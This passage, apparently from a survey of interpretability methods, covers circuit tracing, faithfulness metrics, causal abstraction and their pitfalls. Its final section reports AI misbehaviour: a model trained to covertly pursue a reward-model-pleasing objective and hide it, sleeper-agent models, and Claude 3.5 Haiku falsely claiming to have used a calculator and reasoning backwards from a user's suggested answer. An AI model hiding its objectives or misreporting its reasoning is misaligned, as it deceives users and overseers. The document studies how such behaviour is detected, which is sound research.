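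A second experiment avoided this problem by patching the model's entire state at the line break. The replacement came from a poem that was identical except that the line before the break ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be chance. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't carry the rhyme in its state at the line break. The model could still attend directly to the previous rhyme word, as the Qwen models do. Jacopin regards the result as limiting how far the original finding generalises, not as refuting it. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the whole experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary.

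### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs explain only a small part of what the model did.

Much of the missing computation is in the error nodes. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. The error can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on those words was an error node. The researchers could see features related to refusal afterwards but couldn't trace what had activated them.

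The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. When it answers a question about a famous person, the important fact may be that these features are inactive, which an ordinary graph doesn't show. Comparing the basketball player Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed these features, but choosing that comparison required knowing what to look for.

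Features may also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to split such features more finely. Grouping features by hand hides this problem within one graph, but makes graphs of different prompts harder to compare.

A graph explains a single prompt, and the features that matter for that prompt may not reveal the model's general method. The interpretability company Goodfire encountered this problem in its independent replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The company trained its own cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and used it to explain how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already found neurons that promote years after the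 starting year and suppress those before it.

Goodfire's graph also contained features that favoured later years. But the most influential feature for one of the top answers favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Both help when the starting year is 11, but neither computes "greater than" in general.

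Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem with arithmetic. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 combines two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoders may split such a helix into many separate lookup features, because their training rewards accurate outputs and few active features, but not preserving the geometry.

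### Explaining where heads attend

For many prompts, the most serious omission is how the model forms its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but didn't explain why attention heads attended to that token.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of attention called QK attributions. If autoencoders express the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, a head's score becomes a sum over pairs:

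score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the query, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the key. The formula omits the division by √d. Researchers can then rank the feature pairs by the size of their terms.

They also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. Between distant layers, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. The contribution of one head to an edge is then

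a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A(t, s)

where A(t, s) is the head's attention weight and the other terms describe what it copies. The cost is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the original activations.

For "Aunt Sally", the extended graph showed two stages. At the first "Sally", query features for first names matched key features for titles such as "Aunt", and heads copied the information that an aunt's name had just begun. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because it was a name, and specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. This resembles the standard induction circuit, but the match depends on the kind of name as well as on the repeated word. In the suppression experiment that pointed to self-repair, Haiku produced typical aunts' names instead of "Sally".

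In a multiple-choice example, Haiku correctly chose B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The original graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. QK attributions showed that the heads were attending to "correct answer" features on option B's tokens. These heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the features' role by suppressing them at B and adding them at A or C, which changed the answer. But they couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

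The method can also correct a plausible guess about how a model works. Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the plausible guess, that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

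QK attributions explain attention scores, but softmax turns scores into weights by comparing positions. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 2, so the first receives about 79% of the attention. If a pair of features adds 3 to all three scores, it will rank high among the attributions for the first token, but the weights won't change. Another pair might matter only because it lowers the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by inspecting every position but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

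### Signals between heads

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address this competition with a method called ACC++. They use singular value decomposition to split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where u_k is a direction in the query's residual stream, v_k is the matching direction in the key's, and σ_k is the strength of the match. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method estimates each signal's effect on the attention *weight*, after softmax, and removes the most important signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Something that raises all the scores equally therefore gets no credit. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals traces a circuit back through the model, with no replacement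 model and no corrupted prompt.

The table compares ACC++ with ACC, an earlier version that used scores before softmax. It gives the average number of edges on the Mary and John task and the share of signals that passed an interpretability test.

| Model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

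A signal passed if a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. This test is fairly easy to pass, and the largest model had the lowest share of signals that passed.

The traces also show that GPT-2 small solves the task differently depending on the order of the names. If the opening is "John and Mary" and the right answer is "Mary", several heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and name mover 9.9 uses the mark to find it. With "Mary and John", the same head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A single circuit averaged over both orders would hide this difference. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP's signal, so it can't follow through the MLPs a computation like the step from Dallas to Texas.

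### Neurons and sparse models

Learned features also require a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often used an MLP's output, whose individual dimensions have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations before the output matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

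They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. They used a more accurate attribution method, RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, making neurons as sparse a basis as the autoencoder features they tested.

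Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found 257 influential neurons and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Steering five of the groups changed the top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not. In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

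This is strong evidence that a two-step mechanism isn't an artefact of transcoders. The match between the groups is less impressive because the researchers selected 23 of the 257 neurons for their clear descriptions. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret if its neurons have several unrelated functions. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features more interpretable than neurons, but they compared them only with neurons above an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team didn't report testing the same tracing method with all the neurons included.

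In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) train transformers with sparse weights, so that each unit connects to relatively few others and the circuits are simpler. Researchers can then study the model's own units, without a replacement model or error nodes. But this requires training a new model, whose circuits may differ from those of an existing one such as Llama or Claude.

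## How claims about circuits are tested

A claim about a circuit usually covers which components carry out a behaviour and what algorithm they follow. Researchers test the choice of components by ablating parts of the model and scoring what remains. They test the algorithm by changing an internal variable and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both kinds of test can give high scores for the wrong reasons, and in one case networks with random weights scored highly.

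### Sufficiency, necessity and the faithfulness score

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. If P is a measure of performance, such as the average logit difference, then

sufficiency = P(everything outside the circuit ablated) / P(full model)

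necessity = 1 − P(circuit ablated) / P(full model)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. A circuit that reaches 3 on its own has a sufficiency of 0.75. If ablating the circuit reduces the model's logit difference to 1, its necessity is also 0.75. But the two scores differ when a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the full logit difference alone. Each mechanism then has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

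The whole model is trivially sufficient, so sufficiency means little unless the circuit is small. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested minimality (every head matters once certain others are removed) and completeness (removing the same heads affects the circuit and the full model alike). Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits hard-coded into a model met the criteria well, while circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

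The usual faithfulness score is sufficiency with a baseline subtracted:

faithfulness = [P(circuit) − P(corrupted)] / [P(full model) − P(corrupted)]

where P(corrupted) is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts. Like the recovery score for a single patch, it can go above 1 or below 0. Let the full model's logit difference be 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones. A circuit that reaches 5 scores 9/8, or 1.125, which can happen if it omits heads that lower the right name's logit. A circuit at −5 scores −0.125, because it prefers the wrong name even more strongly than the model does on corrupted prompts.

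A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline, and that on two sentences the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for some Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from dividing the averages, so it doesn't show how much the circuit's performance varies between sentences. Clipping each score to between 0 and 100% removes the extremes, but it also gives a circuit that overshoots the full model the same score as one that matches it exactly.

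### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then kept the Mary and John circuit fixed and varied the method:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With edges at specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed.
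- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, also lowered it.
- The score was higher for sentences that introduce the right name second than for those that introduce it first.

In the ACDC study, the algorithm recovered a compiled transformer's circuit perfectly with zero ablation but poorly with corrupted activations, because the two ablations can define different circuits. In one compiled transformer, for example, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros removes that information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under corrupted activations. When Miller and colleagues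 used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

The right ablation therefore depends on the question. Replacing activations with zeros suits a study of how GPT-2 small comes to produce a name at all, while replacing them with their averages over similar sentences suits a study of how it produces one name rather than another.

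A score that varies with the method might still be good enough for choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October by comparing pairs of equally large circuits. It based its faithfulness score on the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, and measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years, it counted any later year as correct. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the behaviour measure. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement in the faithfulness test. The edited circuits are published ones with some components swapped at random, and the last four rows pool four tasks in pretrained models.

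| Circuits compared | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited, Mary and John | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Found by EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Found by Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

However, the measure of behaviour isn't a neutral standard, because Geng and colleagues also ran the circuits with activations from other prompts when they computed it. In the first column of figures, the two scores therefore use the same kind of ablation and differ only in the metric and the prompts. The scores can be expected to disagree somewhat about circuits that are nearly equal, as many of these were. Among the misranked pairs of discovered circuits, choosing the wrong one lowered the score for behaviour by an average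 of 0.9 to 2 percentage points.

The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than is harder to dismiss, because the circuits wrongly ranked higher with zeros were worse by an average of 25.5 points. It shows that the same circuits rank very differently with zeros than with resampled activations, but not that the ranking with resampled activations is correct.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the replacements cause the errors by giving the circuit's components inputs unlike those in a normal run. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough. This is good causal evidence that the replaced signals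 contribute to the errors. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and covered only misranked pairs, so it doesn't show how easily the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking.

### Causal scrubbing

Even a reliable faithfulness score would not show what the components compute. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis about what information each part of the circuit uses. Researchers replace a part's activations with those from another input that agrees on this information but may differ in everything else. They replace the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

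Suppose the S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit carry only the position of the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with outputs from a sentence that repeats an unrelated name in the same position should then leave the logit difference unchanged. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by 31%, because the heads also carry some information about the name. Full causal scrubbing would make such replacements throughout the circuit at once.

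The method treats every path from input to output separately, as path patching does. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the method impractical. Passing the test is also only as informative as the hypothesis being tested. A hypothesis that every part uses everything about the input permits no real replacements, so the model's performance can't fall.

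### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts with a complete algorithm and tests whether the network implements it. In the Mary and John task, the algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second. Changing the variable from "first" to "second" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

Researchers make the corresponding change in the network by patching in activations from a sentence with the other value, as in distributed alignment search. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

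The formal definition uses two maps. One, τ, translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other, ω, translates each intervention I on the algorithm into one on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network's state after ω(I)) = algorithm's state after I

for every input and every permitted intervention. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this agreement doesn't say where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction adds that requirement by assigning each variable its own separate group of neurons.

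Requiring each variable to have its own group of neurons is too strict if models store variables as directions that span multiple neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activation h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, swap some coordinates of φ(h), and transform the result back. In distributed alignment search, φ is an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

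Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
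- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. An activation identifies its input, so φ can in effect compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. The inverse of φ can then return an activation that makes the network produce the required output, since every output is reachable. The algorithm's computation therefore happens in φ, and the network only has to pass on the result.

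The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the Mary and John task, using a reversible neural network as φ and scoring it on held-out examples. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the maps reached 100% accuracy even when the model's weights were random. The two smallest models never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its score rose along with the model's own accuracy.

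Powerful maps didn't fit every algorithm. On a simpler task, an algorithm that copies its first input and then computes the answer in one step stayed at about 50% interchange accuracy, apparently because the map was too small. But the results for random models show that high interchange accuracy alone can't establish that a model implements an algorithm. Powerful probes have the same problem, since they may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the model.

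### Restricting the alignment map

One response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. Sutter and colleagues have doubts about the restriction because they see no obvious reason why a network made of non-linear functions would store everything linearly. They argue that a map that is too simple may miss a real variable, while one that is too powerful can find a variable that isn't there.

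Using a linear map doesn't remove the second risk either. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's MLP was linear. In November 2026, *Parasite Features* gave conditions under which some linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable being tested. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding a general linear step made spurious pathways more likely.

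A control is therefore more useful than a fixed rule about the type of map. Researchers can fit the same map to a network with random weights, or to an unrelated algorithm, and report the difference in accuracy. The eight-layer map would fail the random-weights check on the Mary and John task. Sutter and colleagues mention that others have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for this purpose.

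The score also depends on which interventions are permitted. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each swap involved about a tenth of the retained neurons, but only 69% when it involved about half. Anyone claiming that one network abstracts another should therefore state which interventions the claim covers.

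### Circuits that change with the data

Circuits estimated from different sets of prompts might differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation by running EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which corresponds to about 72 shared edges for two circuits with 100 edges each.

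Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge varied between prompts, with a standard deviation about half the mean. EAP's gradient estimates were noisier, and their standard deviations often exceeded the mean. Circuits changed less when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they resampled the same prompts (0.561). This is surprising, so the 0.561 may partly reflect the resampling procedure.

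Small choices in the method could matter even more. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086, although both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's equally often. The comparison is less informative on the Mary and John task because the circuits there were poor explanations of the model. They had between 3 and 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on about 70–80% of prompts.

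Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest, tentatively, calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead build stability into the search:

1. They delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and repeat this many times.
2. They run a discovery algorithm on each reduced dataset.
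3. They include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided.

They prove that, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

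If p and τ are both 0.9, then r is 4. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones from EAP-IG and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only a few changed prompts. It also guarantees only stability, so an algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit every time would easily pass.

### Several explanations for one network

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it can't distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. For example, a network could combine "at least one input is true" with "they aren't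 both true", or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, about 536 different assignments of logical operations to a circuit's neurons were consistent with the activations. Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a single explanation either. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

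Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. These networks are tiny and have no attention, so the counts are weak evidence about transformers. However, a larger network for recognising digits also had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers, and the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear with scale should explain why.

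Any of the 85 circuits might do if someone only wants to predict or change a network's output. But having several candidates matters a great deal if they claim that one circuit is *the* mechanism and that disabling it would remove the behaviour.

### Benchmarks

Early comparisons of discovery algorithms treated circuits that researchers had found by hand as the correct answers, but these circuits can be poor references. When Geng and colleagues ran the published circuit for completing Python documentation, its answer matched the full model's only 34% of the time. Circuits from three of the four algorithms they tested did slightly better on average.

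*InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem with 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these models, ACDC recovered the true circuits much more accurately than methods that learn masks, and about as accurately as EAP-IG. In 2026, Geng and colleagues used ten of the models to measure how often each method's circuits gave the same answers as the full model, rather than which edges they recovered. EAP-IG's circuits matched the full model's answers at least 99.7% of the time on every task. ACDC's averages ranged from 97% to 99%, and EAP's from 26% to almost 100%. Because the models are very small and each has only one circuit, success on them is a minimum requirement for a method meant for large language models.

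The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead uses four tasks and five models, with separate tracks for finding circuits and finding variables. The circuit track measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and combines the results into one score. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe report in *MIB* (2025) that attribution methods and learned masks did best on this track. On the variable track, they report that distributed alignment search did best and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

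A competition based on the benchmark has since improved these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. This fits the evidence that single estimates are noisy. The substantial gains in finding variables came from non-linear methods. Sutter and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about those gains, because a more flexible map can raise the score without finding a variable that the model uses. The circuit track has a related weakness, since it rewards faithfulness under a particular ablation.

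### Five dimensions of evaluation

No single score covers all these problems. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed evaluating every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between estimated and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
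| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Overlap between circuits found with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Their effect on this behaviour as a share of their effects on several |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model's output with it |

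"Completeness" is looser here than in Wang and colleagues' work. Ablating the three name movers might noticeably affect nearly every Mary and John sentence, which would give high coverage, even though they are far from the whole circuit. The last dimension also differs in kind from the others because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can help people make predictions without matching how the model works. A high score on it therefore can't make up for a low score on another dimension. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources.

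### Validation and identification

Asiaee gives circuit scores confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like. On the Mary and John task, the study's full 13-head circuit recovered an estimated 97.2% of the clean behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. A circuit of just three name-mover heads recovered an estimated 96.4% and reached the same certification in 110 tests, so certifying high recovery didn't distinguish the full circuit from a much smaller one.

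The test restores the heads' clean outputs in a corrupted run. The name movers' clean outputs already include the effects of earlier heads, so the score is accurate but can't show which heads the computation requires. Asiaee likewise describes the method as solving the problem of estimation but not identification.

Lin and Liu argued in May 2026 that a validation score measures what happened when researchers intervened, and that it supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain identification assumptions, which papers seldom state. The table applies Lin and Liu's assumptions for patching to the Mary and John task.

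| Assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|
| The chosen components include every causal pathway | Wang and colleagues' circuit failed their strictest completeness test |
| The patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant | Makelov and colleagues' direction in an MLP did so |
| The metric captures the behaviour of interest | The logit difference misses how the model comes to favour a name at all |

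Probing relies on assumptions about where a property is located, whether an intervention removes all of it, and whether the resulting change in behaviour reflects the property itself. For causal abstraction, the match between network and algorithm must hold under interventions, and the search must find real matches rather than statistical artefacts.

Their evidence about current practice is weak. They report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which would rarely reveal such a section. The coders agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, little better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.26). They also audited the main text of ten papers and found that six discussed their assumptions in part, but only one person did the coding.

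The argument doesn't depend on these counts. Random networks with perfect interchange accuracy are a clear case of validation succeeding while the conclusion is false. But Lin and Liu's comparison with economics needs a qualification, because economists often need assumptions to estimate an effect at all, whereas researchers can compute a patch's effect exactly by running the model with and without it. Researchers need assumptions to go further and claim that the model normally does the task through the patched component.

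Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Carrying out the test matters more than devoting a separate section to these points. Wang and colleagues had no such section, but they searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose gaps in their circuit, and reported finding some.

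## What the methods have contributed to alignment research

Many researchers who look for circuits hope to make AI safer, while those who first trained probes on language models mostly wanted to know what the models had learned about language. Both groups now use the same methods in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

### How two communities came to share the methods

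*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that language-processing researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference added a track for the subject in 2020. By then they had probes, attention maps and causal tests of individual neurons.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying image models at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the search for circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction and were attracting growing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision, but when the researchers behind it turned to language models in 2021, others were already working towards similar goals. Many newcomers had no background in language processing and came to the field because of the argument that advanced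 AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, where many language-processing researchers never saw their work.

Alignment researchers adopted some older interpretability methods and reinvented others. They took up linear probes, which still faced the old objection that a model may not use the information a probe finds. A popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, although Vig and colleagues had used it on language models two years earlier. Gradient-based attribution also came back into use, even though Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish work on circuits from it.

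Language-processing researchers adopted the circuit framework in return, and the account of induction heads gave them a way to study pairs of heads instead of single ones. Many also began using the word "mechanistic", which attracted students and funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the label often reflects who wrote a paper more than which methods it uses. Some language-processing researchers complained publicly that the newcomers ignored earlier work, including better baselines. This matters for safety because a new method can look impressive until someone compares it with an older, simpler one.

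### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to find it without telling them what it was. Barez and colleagues describe this audit as a stand-in for a harder problem, in which a future model develops a hidden goal without anyone intending it. The teams used different techniques, so the audit also provided a way to compare those techniques.

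Lindsey and colleagues report that the model first learned from fictional documents about reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to satisfy some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to satisfy the others too, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

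Lindsey and colleagues then studied this model with attribution graphs. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only when the fictional study was discussed. But when they formatted 100 short questions and statements as messages to an assistant, the feature was active on all 100, compared with only one without that formatting. The reward models' preferences seemed to have become part of the model's role as an assistant.

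The researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones, and measured how often the model still showed behaviours that the documents had described:

| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Ending a list of law schools with advice to call 9-1-1 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| Ending the same list with advice to vote | 56% | 0% |

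The features for reward models' preferences had less influence on the model's habit of recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from general cooking features, probably because training had reinforced this habit directly. Suppressing the preference features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Behavioural tests could easily have found these habits, since adding chocolate to soup is unusual. Showing that the habits had a common cause would have been harder, because the model had learned not to reveal it. The graphs helped with this, but Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, so they didn't have to discover it as the auditors did. Someone who could search the training data might also have found the fictional documents without looking inside the model.

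Language models can now carry out some audits themselves, but Barez and colleagues report that tools for examining a model's internals don't yet clearly help them. One such tool is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Behavioural tests are weaker when a model misbehaves only after a rare signal. Barez and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to do this. Standard behavioural evaluations missed the deception, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected it from the models' activations.

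### When written reasoning doesn't match the computation

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which would make them easier to supervise if the text reflected how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with attribution graphs on three problems:

- Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by computing the square root of 64, and its written reasoning matched the graph.
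- It can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When asked to, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no evidence of a real calculation.
- In another version of the cosine problem, Haiku had to multiply the result by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5.

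Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division moved the third answer away from 0.8, so the model had used them. The evidence about the second problem is weaker because the graphs leave out much of the computation, and Haiku could have used some statistical knowledge to improve its guess. Even without a graph, though, we know that the claim about the calculator was false.

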